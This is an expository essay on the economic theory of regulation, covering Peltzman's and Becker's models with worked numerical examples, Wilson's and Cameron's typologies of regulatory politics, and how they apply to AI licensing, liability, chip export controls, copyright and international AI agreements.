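The monopoly price is the one that earns the firms the most, so a very small cut from it costs them almost nothing. A politician who gets any support from lower prices will therefore set the price below the monopoly level. This explains why an industry gets less than a cartel would want, even without the procedural costs and powerful outsiders that Stigler described.

Peltzman also concluded that a politician would side completely with users only if profits earned no support. This is slightly too strong, because the politician would also leave the price at the competitive level if raising it enough to produce the first dollar of profit would lose more support than that dollar would gain.

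### An invented industry

In an illustrative example, users buy 10 − p units at a price of p, and each unit costs 2 to make. The majority function is M = ln π − p/3, where π is profit, equal to (p − 2) × (10 − p). Because ln is the natural logarithm, each extra dollar of profit adds less support than the last.

In the table, users' surplus is the most that users would have paid for what they buy, minus what they do pay. Waste is how far the sum of profit and users' surplus falls below its level at the competitive price.

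| Price | Profit | Users' surplus | Waste | Net support (M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (competitive) | 0 | 32 | 0 | −∞ |
| 3 | 7 | 24.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 4 (political) | 12 | 18 | 2 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 15 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 1.04 |
| 6 (monopoly) | 16 | 8 | 8 | 0.77 |

Net support is greatest at a price of 4, which gives the firms three-quarters of the monopoly profit. At that price, one more dollar of profit adds 1/12 of a unit of support. Profit changes by 4 dollars per unit of price, so giving up a dollar of profit allows a price cut of 1/4. Price cuts add support at a rate of 1/3 of a unit per unit of price, so this cut also adds 1/12.

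Now suppose that the firms also have a fixed cost of 9, however much they produce. A monopolist would still charge 6, because the cost is the same at any price. The political price rises from 4 to 5, which leaves the firms a profit of 6 instead of the 3 they would have made at the old price. The increase takes 5.5 in surplus from users and recovers 3 for the firms. Peltzman expected that, in general, users under regulation would absorb part of a rise in the firms' costs and receive part of the savings when costs fell.

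### Predictions

In Peltzman's model, no single group gets all the gains from regulation. Producers benefit in most cases, but the politician withholds some of what they could have had and uses it to win users' support.

The balance between firms and users should shift with the economy. In a slump, the politician makes both sides bear some of the loss, so firms lose less than they would without protection. In a boom, both sides share the gain, so users get some of what a monopolist would have kept. Changing demand in the invented industry, with no fixed cost, shows the effect.

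| Units that users buy | Political price | Monopoly price | Political price as a share of the way from competition to monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 − p (slump) | 3.5 | 4.25 | 67% |
| 10 − p (normal) | 4 | 6 | 50% |
| 19.5 − p (boom) | 4.5 | 10.75 | 29% |

The monopoly price more than doubles between slump and boom, while the political price rises by less than a third. Peltzman thought this could explain apparent contradictions in American law. During the depression of the 1930s, for example, Congress let industries draw up codes that limited competition, although the antitrust laws had long forbidden firms to limit competition on their own. These price figures assume that a price rise loses the politician the same amount of support whatever the state of demand, but Peltzman could not rule out a change in users' political response to prices as demand grows.

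His analysis also implies that a regulated firm's high profits are weaker evidence of capture than people tend to assume. In the model, when costs fall or demand rises, a politician can increase profits and hold prices down at the same time, so the most profitable regulated firms should be those with the lowest prices.

The theory predicts that growing industries will attract regulation, because growth increases the amount a politician can redistribute. Peltzman pointed to electricity and telephones early in the twentieth century, trucking and airlines in the 1930s and 1940s, natural gas in the 1950s, and cars and drugs in the 1960s. He called this pattern suggestive and asked for a systematic test. His list includes only regulated industries, so we can't tell from it how many growing industries governments left unregulated.

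An oligopoly, an industry with a few sellers, should attract regulation least if its price already lies between the competitive and monopoly levels. A politician's incentive to regulate is the support gained by changing the price. In the invented industry, a politician who moves the price to 4 gains 0.38 units of support if it starts at the monopoly level of 6, but only 0.11 if it starts at 5. The gain is also large if the price starts near the competitive level, although it is infinite at exactly 2 only because of the logarithm. The growth and oligopoly predictions conflict for an industry with few sellers and fast-growing demand, such as frontier AI.

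A natural monopoly is an industry in which one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could. The oligopoly prediction helps explain why American governments regulated both apparent natural monopolies, such as railways and telephones, and industries with many competitors, such as trucking, taxis and farming. But Peltzman admitted the model did not explain why governments had been so slow to regulate many kinds of shops and factories that also had many competitors.

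All of these predictions are about changes. The model can predict which way a price should move when costs or demand change, but not how much an industry will get without separate evidence of its political strength. Peltzman deliberately left open which groups have the power to get what they want, and treated the shape of the majority function much as economists treat a shopper's tastes. The example gives a political price of 4 only because the formula contains p/3. With p/2 instead, users would matter more and the price would be about 3.5.

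### A test on air fares

Peltzman wrote that his paper contained almost no tests of the theory, but he did test it on American air fares. A long flight costs less per mile than a short one, because some costs are the same for every flight. He expected a regulator who wants broad support to spread this saving among all passengers by setting fares further above cost on long flights than on short ones. This is a form of cross-subsidy, in which some users pay extra so that others can pay less.

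By contrast, a cartel interested only in profit would increase its markup with distance up to about 600 miles, because cars and trains compete with planes on shorter trips. Beyond that, the competition largely disappears, so the markup would level off.

Using cost estimates for 29 routes in 1968, Peltzman found that the ratio of price to cost rose by about 0.17 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in distance, on flights both above and below 600 miles. This favours the political explanation. When he repeated the calculation for 1974, he found almost no relationship between distance and this ratio. By then the Civil Aeronautics Board had begun to base fares on costs. Between 1968 and 1975 it let fares on the shortest routes more than double, while those on the longest rose by less than 30 per cent.

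A regulator that cared only about political support would not have given up this cross-subsidy, and Peltzman wrote that he would not pretend the model explained why this one did. Three years after the period he studied, Congress passed a law that deregulated the airlines altogether.

### Waste as a limit

In *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983), Gary Becker, another Chicago economist, focused less on politicians than on how hard taxpayers and the recipients of subsidies press for what they want. The outcome depends on how effectively each group applies pressure, how many members it has, and the transfer's deadweight cost, which is the part of one side's loss that nobody gains.

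The government's budget connects the two groups:

n_t·F(R_t) = n_s·G(R_s).

Each of n_t taxpayers loses R_t, but only F(R_t) of it becomes revenue, because taxes also discourage useful work and trade. Each of n_s recipients gains R_s, which costs the government G(R_s), an amount that exceeds R_s if the subsidy encourages wasteful behaviour. The greater the waste, the more taxpayers lose for each dollar that recipients gain, so taxpayers apply more political pressure and recipients apply less.

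The invented industry shows why this limits a transfer. Raising the price from 2 to 3 gives the firms 7 and costs users 7.5, so the two sides have almost equal stakes. Raising it from 5 to 6 gives the firms only 1 but costs users 4.5. The firms would spend at most 1 to get that last increase, while users, if they could organise, would spend up to 4.5 to stop it.

Becker's model allows for rules that serve the public. A measure that corrects a market failure creates value, so the winners gain more than the losers lose and have more reason to lobby. Becker thus combined the view that governments correct market failures with the view that they favour the powerful. The argument also helps to explain why most competitive industries have no price regulation, since raising prices in a market that works well creates waste from the start. But users who cannot organise may lose without resisting, and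 Becker's theory still predicts that well-organised producers will do well.

Becker and Mulligan (2003), in *Deadweight Costs and the Size of Government*, argue that less wasteful taxes weaken political resistance to spending, so a government that collects revenue more efficiently will collect and spend more of it.

Becker's reasoning suggests that groups should settle on the least wasteful way to make a transfer, because both sides could share the saving. But governments often use methods that look much more wasteful than cash. *Inefficient Redistribution*, an article in the American Political Science Review, explains this using farm subsidies. If farmers' political power depends on their numbers, they may prefer a subsidy on crop prices to a payment they could keep after they quit farming. The price subsidy wastes more, but it keeps people in farming, which protects their power to win future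 subsidies.

The threat of new competitors is another reason, which Stigler had already used to explain why oil refiners preferred import quotas. Rasmusen and Zupan (1991), in *Extending the economic theory of regulation to the form of policy*, compared several kinds of favour in a numerical example with the same unit cost and monopoly price as the invented industry above, but half the demand. One company earns a profit of 8 until ten others can enter. A government subsidy of 1 per unit then costs taxpayers 4.5 and leaves the original company with no profit, because competition passes the whole subsidy on to users. Government purchases of the product do not help the company either. A barrier that keeps the ten out preserves the full 8, and the government pays only to administer it while users bear the rest of the cost.

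### The deregulation of the 1970s and 1980s

The theory's hardest test came when American governments began removing the kind of rules it had been invented to explain. If politicians and industries had created the rules for their own benefit, it was unclear why they would give them up. Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, defended the theory by asking whether deregulation had come in the industries where the theory predicted it would.

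The market-failure view predicts deregulation when the original failure disappears, whereas the economic theory predicts it when the groups behind a rule lose political influence or when the rule no longer brings them enough to be worth defending. Peltzman concentrated on the latter. *Summary of the Papers* (Baily 1989) reports Peltzman's conclusions on seven industries.

| Industry | What changed before deregulation | Peltzman's judgement |
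|---|---|---|
| Railways | Competition from trucks made regulation unprofitable for their owners | Fits the theory |
| Trucking | Unionised workers earned over 30% extra, and the premium was growing | Does not fit |
| Airlines | Competition in service used up gains once worth about 10% of revenue | Fits the theory |
| Long-distance telephone | Microwave links made it practical to have several companies | Fits the market-failure view better |
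| Stock brokerage | Large investors obtained extra services or traded outside the exchange | Fits the theory |
| Banking | Limits on interest rates drove savers to unregulated competitors | Fits the theory |
| Oil | A jump in world prices enriched producers, and price controls gave some of the gain to users | Fits the theory |

Airlines show how the gains from regulation could disappear while the rules stayed in force. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares, but airlines could still compete by offering more flights. The share of seats they filled fell from 63 per cent in the 1950s to 48 per cent in the early 1970s. Jet aircraft made the problem worse by allowing more non-stop services, and the Board let more airlines compete on long routes. By 1978, in Peltzman's view, airlines had little left to gain from regulation.

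Trucking was the theory's clearest failure. The workers' premium should have given them a strong reason to defend the rules, and they did, but they lost. Peltzman noted that the trucking companies were doing less well than the workers, and that the deregulated railways had become tougher competitors, but he did not think this was enough to reconcile the theory with the outcome. The market-failure view does not explain the outcome either, since trucking had never shown much sign of a market failure and its technology had not changed.

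Peltzman concluded that most of the cases fitted the theory and that only the telephone case gave much support to the alternative. Two economists who discussed his paper, Roger Noll and Michael Levine, disputed the evidence. Baily reports that they argued the gains from regulation were still rising in airlines and telecommunications when deregulation came. They also pointed out that the railways had lost money for years before Congress acted, so losses alone cannot explain the timing. Noll added that Peltzman had tested the theory against only one alternative, leaving out a large body of research on voting.

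Another difficulty is that the theory is consistent with opposite responses to the railways' shrinking gains from regulation. When trucks began to take the railways' freight, the government first regulated trucks as well, which protected the railways' remaining gains. Four decades later, a further decline in those gains led to deregulation. The 1976 model contains the same ambiguity, because a shrinking industry gives a politician a reason to protect its producers but also makes regulating it less rewarding. Without a way to tell in advance which effect will be stronger, the theory is better at explaining past deregulation than at predicting it.

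The oil case is also weak evidence for Peltzman's theory, because the theory could have explained a different outcome just as easily. Producers benefited from quotas before prices jumped and had to accept price controls afterward, and Peltzman counted both as support because the politician was balancing two groups. If producers had kept the whole gain, he could have attributed that to their political strength.

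### A public-interest explanation

Levine (1981) had proposed a different explanation in *Revisionism Revised?*, while the reforms were still under way. He pointed out that scholars had come to agree that regulation serves private groups just as the government was removing rules on brokerage fees, airlines and trucking. He suggested that Congress and the agencies do try to promote the general welfare, but that private interests sometimes mislead them. Mistakes can last long because voters pay little attention, but eventually somebody publicises them and the government corrects them.

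McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation* describes a similar account by the political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, who accept that industries had captured the agencies. In their account, politicians then used public hearings to expose the agencies' protection of these industries, with help from economists and reformers such as Alfred Kahn, whom the government appointed to head the Civil Aeronautics Board.

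This explanation fits trucking well because it does not require the losers to have become weak or poor. It is less convincing about timing. The correction took forty years for the airlines, and the idea that governments eventually correct mistakes is as hard to disprove as Peltzman's balancing of interests.

Levine also considered how a supporter of the economic theory might account for the reforms. Research on the effects of regulation had made it easier for voters to learn what the rules cost them, and rising levels of education may have helped. Voters might also feel a duty to take part even when a single vote is unlikely to matter. But if voters act partly from public duty, there is no obvious reason to assume that politicians never do. Supporters who accept that point can keep the theory only by giving up part of its central assumption, that everyone in politics pursues private gain.

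Deregulation was one of several developments that the theory did not explain well. In an essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman mentions "reverse capture", in which regulation creates the industry that benefits from it, as with biofuels. Hardly any industry existed beforehand to ask for the rules. The theory was no better at explaining the pollution and safety rules of the 1970s, which industries resisted.

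In the 1976 model, a politician can act against producers if enough users would notice and reward it. The model does not explain how millions of people with little at stake in any one factory came to notice pollution, or who persuaded them that it was worth voting on.

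## Four kinds of regulatory politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought that large publics win when somebody takes up their cause, and that economists had left such advocates out of their theories. In the late 1970s he sent some of his students to study how American regulatory agencies worked. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he wanted to test the claim that industries capture their regulators, which he thought was misguided. The 1980 book of the same name, edited by Wilson, covers nine regulatory programmes. In its last chapter he sorts regulation by how widely its gains and costs are spread.

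### Who gains and who pays

The cases in this table come from the book and from Wilson's work in the years before it.

| Kind of politics | Gains | Costs | A case Wilson used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Concentrated | Diffuse | Protection of American airlines from new competitors |
| Entrepreneurial | Diffuse | Concentrated | Car safety laws of the 1960s |
| Interest-group | Concentrated | Concentrated | Laws on unfair labour practices |
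| Majoritarian | Diffuse | Diffuse | Social Security, the federal pension system |

Stigler took client politics to be the typical case. According to Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, Wilson expected the industry in such cases to use the rule to keep newcomers out and limit price competition. He also expected it to avoid publicity, since those who pay for the rule might organise if they heard about it. If the rule became controversial anyway, the industry would defend it as necessary for safety or to prevent fraud.

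Interest-group politics is much more visible because two organised sides are fighting, and neither can dominate permanently. The rule works like a contract between them, which each side keeps trying to renegotiate in the courts or with the help of new allies.

The car safety laws are harder for the economic theory to explain. By Olson's reasoning, four American carmakers should have beaten some hundred million drivers. They lost in 1966, after the lawyer Ralph Nader had written a bestseller about unsafe cars, General Motors had hired detectives to investigate him, and the company's president had apologised at a Senate hearing. Wilson called this kind of politics entrepreneurial because it depends on somebody like Nader, or a legislator who sees a chance to win attention. Such campaigns usually attack an evil and, if possible, a company to blame for it. Compromise would weaken their moral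 appeal, so the resulting law may be less suited to the problem than to the campaign.

In majoritarian politics, no small group has much reason to lobby for or against the rule. The outcome depends mostly on whether people think the matter is the government's business.

Rules on the same subject can produce different kinds of politics. In Gustavsson's summary, Wilson uses a licence to run a television station as an example of a concentrated benefit, which could lead to client politics. He also uses two companies fighting over a television licence as an example of a struggle between organised interests, so the kind of politics depends on whether a rival competes for the licence.

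### What economists had left out

In *Models of Regulation*, a review of the book, DeLong (1982) reports that Wilson found capture theory much too simple but did not try to replace it with another general theory. Wilson thought a single explanation of regulation would be about as useful as a single explanation of disease.

Wilson also thought people applied the word "capture" selectively. In a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…*, he argued that if airlines try to capture their regulator, professors will presumably try to capture the National Science Foundation, and environmentalists the government's environmental advisers. People tend to call such efforts "citizen participation" when they approve of them.

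Wilson's main complaint was about how economists treated officials. In Stigler's account, agency staff carry out the policies that politicians have sold. Wilson thought several things motivated them, including their workload, the opinion of their professional colleagues and their own convictions. John DiIulio, his former student and textbook co-author, recalls in The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (2012) that Wilson thought self-interest explained the behavior of most career criminals but not of most career public servants.

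Wilson stressed fear of scandal as one motive of regulators. An official at the Food and Drug Administration gets into much more trouble for approving a drug that turns out to harm people than for delaying a good drug while patients die waiting for it. The Environmental Protection Agency would not seriously consider charging companies for their pollution, because critics would have accused it of selling licences to pollute. An agency that writes a rule for every remote possibility may look hungry for power when it is only protecting itself. Officials who license AI models would probably have the same fear, which could favour established developers, as Carpenter described for drug companies.

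Beliefs mattered too. Wilson wrote that an agency's choices reflect what its executives learned in college ten or twenty years earlier. DeLong adds that capture theory itself became one of these beliefs and greatly affected the regulatory politics of the 1960s and 1970s. Its spread may help explain the deregulation of trucking, which Peltzman found hard to explain.

Nine case studies can refute the claim that capture always happens, but they can't show how often it does, especially as Wilson admitted choosing the agencies "by no particular plan". Beliefs and motives are also easy to cite as causes once the outcome is known. Wilson's scheme is most useful where it predicts the outcome, which it does whenever we can tell beforehand who will gain and who will lose.

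### A licence for large training runs

Suppose that a developer needs a government licence before it trains a model above some threshold of computing power. This is a form of entry control, and its place in the scheme depends on what the established developers think of it. An established developer comes out ahead if

P > L + D,

where P is the yearly profit that the licence protects from newcomers, L is the cost of complying, and D is the profit lost because the company's own models come out later.

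In a hypothetical example, newcomers would cost each established developer $500 million a year if no licence were required. A licence would cost each established developer $100 million a year in compliance and $200 million a year in delays. If it stopped all the newcomers, each established developer would gain $200 million a year overall and should lobby for it. The users who pay higher prices are numerous and each lose little, so this is client politics.

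Suppose instead that the licence applies in only one country, and that 60 per cent of the lost profit would go to newcomers who train their models elsewhere. P falls to $200 million, and each established developer loses $100 million a year. The developers are likely to resist, while any gain in safety is spread over the whole public. The licence is now a case of entrepreneurial politics, so it needs someone like Ralph Nader to campaign for it.

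Established companies may also disagree among themselves. In 2009 Philip Morris supported an American law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over cigarettes. Its main rivals opposed the law, arguing that tighter limits on advertising would preserve the lead of Marlboro, Philip Morris's brand. An AI developer with the best-known product might similarly want a licensing requirement that its closest competitor fears.

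### Testing with liability

A duty to test models for dangerous abilities, combined with liability for harm the models cause, belongs in the entrepreneurial cell because a few developers bear the cost and the benefit is spread among everyone a model might otherwise have harmed.

Adding liability to a testing rule changes the kind of politics it produces. Testing a model costs about the same however many people use it, so a large company can easily absorb an expense that could stop a small one. A rule that required only testing could therefore turn into client politics. Liability grows with the number of users, so the biggest developers have the most to lose from it.

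California came close to adopting such a rule in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, with support from AI safety groups, got a bill through the legislature that would have required safety plans for the most expensive models and let the state's attorney general sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Olson would not have expected an entrepreneur to win over a majority of legislators against some of the richest companies in the world, but the companies could still stop the bill by persuading the governor.

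A disaster would help the next attempt, though perhaps less than expected. In the Niskanen Center interview *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy*, the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee say corporate scandals often mobilise the public against big business. Scandals have a mixed record of changing policy, especially in the United States.

### Chips and copyright

The United States limits exports of advanced AI chips to China, and has moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to computing power rented from data centres in other countries. The official purpose is national security, which is a diffuse benefit, while the costs are concentrated on chip sellers such as Nvidia. This looks like entrepreneurial politics, with security officials as the entrepreneurs.

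Interest-group politics fits better, because some large companies also gain. American AI developers compete with Chinese ones and need the same scarce chips. In 2025 Congress considered a bill that would have made chip makers serve American customers before selling to China. Amazon and Microsoft supported it, Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. Wilson expected fights of this kind to produce a bargain that both sides keep renegotiating, and the rules have changed often. In August 2025, for example, the government agreed to let Nvidia sell a weaker chip to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

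A limit on remote access to chips shifts part of the cost to companies that rent out computing power, such as Amazon and Microsoft. A cloud company can therefore favour limits on selling chips to China but oppose limits on renting them to Chinese customers.

The export limits give Chinese chip makers such as Huawei a concentrated gain by removing their strongest foreign competitor from their home market. This is not a case of capture, because the companies did not need to lobby for the gain in Washington.

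Copyright duties for training data, such as a duty to pay for the works a model learns from, also produce interest-group politics. Developers would pay, and publishers, record companies and news organisations would collect. Both sides have enough at stake to hire good lawyers. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle a claim that it had downloaded pirated books. Individual writers and illustrators are numerous and mostly have too little at stake to fight alone, but publishers and authors' associations can act for them. Users are absent from this fight, though they would pay more if licensing costs raised prices.

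### Statements of principle

A declaration that AI should be safe and benefit everyone is majoritarian politics, because everyone gains a little, at least in theory, and no particular group bears the burden. Taxpayers had to fund Social Security, Wilson's standard case, but such a declaration may cost nothing.

Signing a voluntary accord can be worthwhile for a company that hopes to avoid stricter rules. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the leaders of six large American technology companies signed one in the autumn of 2026. If such an accord takes the place of a law, the companies receive a concentrated benefit, and the politics are closer to client politics, even though they look majoritarian.

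### The starting point matters

Whether a rule makes somebody better or worse off depends on what it is compared with, and Wilson's scheme does not specify which comparison to use. Gustavsson illustrates this with Swedish income tax. Compared with having no income tax, a 65 per cent rate on high earners takes from a few people and gives to many. But if the rate is already 65 per cent, cutting it to 60 per cent gives to a few at the expense of many.

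Wilson distinguished between adopting a new policy and amending an old one. He thought that organised groups could rarely get an important new policy adopted on their own, because it first requires a change in public opinion, often after a dramatic event. Amendments depend more on who gains and loses from the existing policy. He argued in his 1975 essay *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State* that a programme which benefits a particular group becomes very hard for a majority to change, even if the government created it for the common good.

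An AI licence could follow this path. Developers might resist it at first, lose that fight after an accident, and spend money on complying. They would then have reason to oppose a later proposal to make licences cheap and easy to get, because it would help their competitors.

Peter Schuck, another reviewer of Wilson's book, asked what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. DeLong calls the question crucial and the situation common. Much of AI policy fits this description. Nobody can say how many people a safety test would save, or whether established developers will need protection from newcomers in five years. Companies and politicians have to act on guesses, so persuading them to guess differently can change which side they take.

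### Cameron's objection

The Princeton political scientist Charles Cameron keeps Wilson's names for the four kinds of politics but rejects his way of telling them apart. In *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter for students of political analysis, he objects that the distribution of costs and benefits is "endogenous", meaning that politics produces it. It therefore can't be an independent cause of the politics.

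The concentration of costs in a finished law may be a result of the fight over it, because legislators decide who pays partly according to who is lobbying them. For an accident with an AI model, they can concentrate the cost by making the developer liable, or spread it among taxpayers by having the government compensate the victims. They can also weaken opposition to a requirement by delaying it or exempting small firms.

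Cameron asks instead whether the supporters and opponents of a proposal are organised. A group counts as organised if it understands its interests, can turn them into a practical programme, can act together, and can reward or punish politicians.

| | Opponents organised | Opponents not organised |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters organised | Interest-group politics | Client politics |
| Supporters not organised | Entrepreneurial politics | Majoritarian politics |

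The two versions often give the same result, because groups with concentrated stakes find it easier to organise. The results differ for people who have a great deal at stake but cannot act. Cameron's example is the future victims of gun violence, who do not yet know who they are. The future victims of an AI accident do not know either, so they would have no lobby beforehand even if the harm were concentrated on a few thousand people.

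The change also affects where the licence is placed. Established developers are organised whatever they decide to support. If they want the licence, the politics depends on whether smaller developers, makers of open-weight models and business customers organise against it. If these groups do, the result is interest-group politics, even though the licence and its costs are the same. Similarly, testing with liability moves out of the entrepreneurial cell if safety groups become strong enough to punish politicians who oppose it.

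Such groups have become more common. Cameron counts 13,776 organisations in a 2006 directory of Washington lobbies, more than twice as many as in 1981. Companies, trade associations and professional bodies made up 52 per cent of the 2006 total and public interest groups only 4 per cent, but the number of public interest groups had more than doubled since 1981.

However, politics also produces organisation, so Cameron's objection applies to his own version too. American governments helped to create the Farm Bureau by paying for county agents. Wansley (2019) argues that lawmakers can do this deliberately. In his account, laws that created new interest groups, or changed the incentives of old ones, led to rules on climate change, air bags and toxic waste that powerful industries had previously blocked. Liability for AI accidents might similarly give insurers a reason to demand better testing.

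Counting a group as organised only if it can reward or punish politicians is also somewhat circular, since that is close to saying that powerful groups are powerful. Still, a researcher can check a group's staff, money and membership before a vote, when the final distribution of costs may not yet be settled. Cameron's version seems better for predicting a particular fight, and Wilson's for guessing which groups will eventually organise.

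### Without a world electorate

Client politics is probably easier when governments make rules together. An industry benefits when the people who pay for a rule don't notice it, and few of them follow the meetings of a technical committee in another country.

Interest-group politics can turn a dispute between companies into one between governments. In November 2026, *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, published in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, attacked a declaration by the United States and nine partners on coordinating policy for sensitive technologies and supply chains. China is one of the main targets of American chip limits. Majoritarian politics also occurs among governments, which can easily agree on a principle that burdens none of them much.

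Entrepreneurial politics is the hardest of the four kinds to practice internationally. Nader could appeal to Americans who would vote for or against members of Congress. International negotiators don't face a world electorate, so an entrepreneur has to work through many national publics or find governments that already want the rule.

The best evidence that this can succeed is the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. Member states adopted it in 2003, and more than 180 parties have since joined. A few rich companies sold most of the world's cigarettes outside China, while the benefits of less smoking were spread over billions of people. The companies lobbied against strong terms, but the convention still requires health warnings on at least 30 per cent of the main surfaces of a pack, and a comprehensive ban on tobacco advertising wherever a country's constitution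 allows one. It also requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests.

The convention's entrepreneur was Gro Harlem Brundtland, who made tobacco a priority when she became head of the World Health Organization in 1998. She had been prime minister of Norway, which had banned tobacco advertising in 1975. Health groups from many countries formed an alliance to lobby the negotiators. American lawsuits had just forced the tobacco companies to release millions of pages of internal documents, which gave the campaign evidence and someone to blame. In Cameron's terms, the politics had moved from entrepreneurial to interest-group because the supporters had organised.

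The industry's defeat was only partial. The convention sets no minimum tax and no penalty for governments that ignore it, and the United States signed but never ratified it. In a 2019 paper in the medical journal BMJ, Steven Hoffman and colleagues found no clear sign that the convention had made world cigarette consumption fall faster.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, is attempting something similar for AI. On 30 November 2026 he called for a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims.

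- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

As general aims, these belong to majoritarian politics, and a government could agree to them without requiring anything of its companies. Mandatory reporting and outside checks would be different because a few developers would bear the cost. If the Compact included those measures, it would need what the tobacco campaign had.

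Burnham has behaved much like one of Wilson's entrepreneurs. He warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI builds itself without human control, and pointed to a recent cyberattack on Britain's welfare department that seemed to involve AI tools. He also questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the risks. But he answers to British voters, and most of the leading developers are American.

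The American government has shown little interest in binding rules. In September 2026 a White House official said that Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). The G20 works by consensus, so American opposition could remove any burdensome provision from the text. President Trump has also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star. Burnham has presented Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*), but a broker can achieve little if one of the main parties does not want a deal.

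The order of events also differs from the tobacco case. Norway and several other countries had strict tobacco laws long before the convention, so negotiators could point to rules that worked. Britain plans to seek an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Voters and negotiators will therefore have no British example to judge.

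Tobacco and AI differ most in what a government can achieve alone. A country that joins the tobacco convention can tax cigarettes and ban advertising within its own borders, and its people will be healthier even if the United States never ratifies. But it cannot inspect a model that a company trains in California, and it may still suffer if that model helps someone attack its hospitals. An AI treaty with mandatory checks, unlike a tobacco treaty, therefore probably cannot work without the largest companies' home government. Its supporters will have to persuade American voters, or at least make American politicians worry that voters are about to take notice.

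## What changes when governments bargain with one another

In Peltzman's model, a politician sets one price in one country. The firms, users and voters are all in that country, the voters can see roughly what the politician has done, no other government has a say, and nobody can escape the rule by leaving. None of these assumptions fully holds when several governments make a rule together. Some of the changes help an industry and others hinder it, so this section changes one assumption at a time.

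### Foreign users do not vote

The industry invented earlier to illustrate Peltzman's model had demand of 10 − p, a unit cost of 2 and a majority function of ln π − p/3. If half the users live abroad, they cannot vote against the politician, and the weight on price falls from 1/3 to 1/6. Writing w for that weight, the politician's preferred price satisfies

(12 − 2p) / [(p − 2)(10 − p)] = w.

| Users who live in the producing state | Weight on price (w) | Price that wins the most support | Price that is best for the state's residents as a whole |
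|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1/3 | 4 | 2 |
| Half | 1/6 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| None | 0 | 6 | 6 |

In the last column, a dollar of profit counts the same as a dollar of surplus for users at home, and everyone abroad is ignored. A government that served all its residents impartially would set the competitive price of 2 if every user lived at home, but if half of them lived abroad, it would set a price almost as high as a politician who wanted only political support would. A high price for foreigners is therefore poor evidence that an industry has captured its government.

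When the price rises from 4 to 4.8, the firms gain about 2.5 and users lose about 4.4. Foreigners bear half of that loss, so the producing state has a net gain of 0.3 and the rest of the world loses 2.2. A state with users and no producers would prefer a price of 2, the lowest at which the firms will sell.

Suppose the two governments bargain and settle on the price that gives them the most total support. Each loses p/6 from a higher price, which adds up to p/3, so the price goes back to 4. At that price the producing state's politician loses 0.06 units of support and the foreign politician gains 0.13, so a deal is possible if the foreign government has something to offer in return. The result also depends on treating a unit of support as equally valuable to both governments, which is a strong assumption when one is much more powerful.

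American AI developers have users in almost every country, so a larger share of their customers cannot vote for the government that regulates them than was true of electric utilities under state regulation. For the same reason, when a government weighs the cost of testing a model against the harm the model might do, it has little electoral reason to count harm to people abroad.

### Rival lobbies

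Grossman and Helpman (1995), in *Trade Wars and Trade Talks*, worked out a full model of this kind for tariffs, building partly on Stigler and Peltzman. There are two countries. Each organised industry promises its own government contributions that depend on the policy the government adopts, and the government tries to maximise

G = C + a·W.

C is total contributions, W is the average voter's welfare, and *a* is how much the government values a dollar of welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. People without a lobby count only through W.

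When the governments don't negotiate, each ignores the effect of its tariffs on people abroad. Take an organised industry that competes with imports and whose owners are a tiny share of the voters. Its tariff rate, t, is

t = S + 1/e*, where S = X / (a·R).

- X is the industry's output.
- R is the amount by which imports would fall for each unit of extra tariff if the world price stayed the same.
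- e* is the percentage by which foreign firms would increase their exports if the price they received rose by 1 per cent.

S is the part of the tariff that comes from lobbying. The other part, 1/e*, arises because a large country can push down the price it pays foreign sellers, and even a government that cared only about its own public would charge that part. If, for illustration, S is 0.10 and e* is 4, the tariff is 35 per cent, and lobbying accounts for 10 percentage points of it.

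In the second half of the model the governments negotiate, and the lobbies make their contributions depend on the agreement. Grossman and Helpman assume that the governments do not leave any deal on the table that both would prefer. The term 1/e* then disappears, because one country's gain from it is the other's loss, with some waste on top. What remains is

t − t* = S − S*,

where t* is the rate at which the other country subsidises its exports and S* is the strength of its own lobby. If S is 0.10 and S* is 0.06, the home industry ends up with 4 points of net protection. If the two lobbies are equally strong, prices are the same as under free trade, even though both governments take contributions. Talks neutralise much of the lobbies' power by setting them against each other.

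The evidence for this is thin, as Grossman and Helpman acknowledge. They cite a finding that American tariff cuts were largest in industries where Canadian producers had the biggest share of the American market. Ralph Ossa later combined a model of the same kind of lobbying with data, and estimated that governments could gain an average of 0.5 per cent from future trade negotiations.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to AI. It requires an organised industry on each side. The United States and China both have frontier developers, but most countries have users and no developers, so in talks with them S* is zero and the American lobby keeps all its influence. The result also requires the lobbies to oppose each other, as they do over tariffs, because a tariff moves profit from one country's firms to another's. A licence that kept newcomers out everywhere would help the established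 developers of both countries, so their lobbies would push the same way and nothing in the model would offset their influence.

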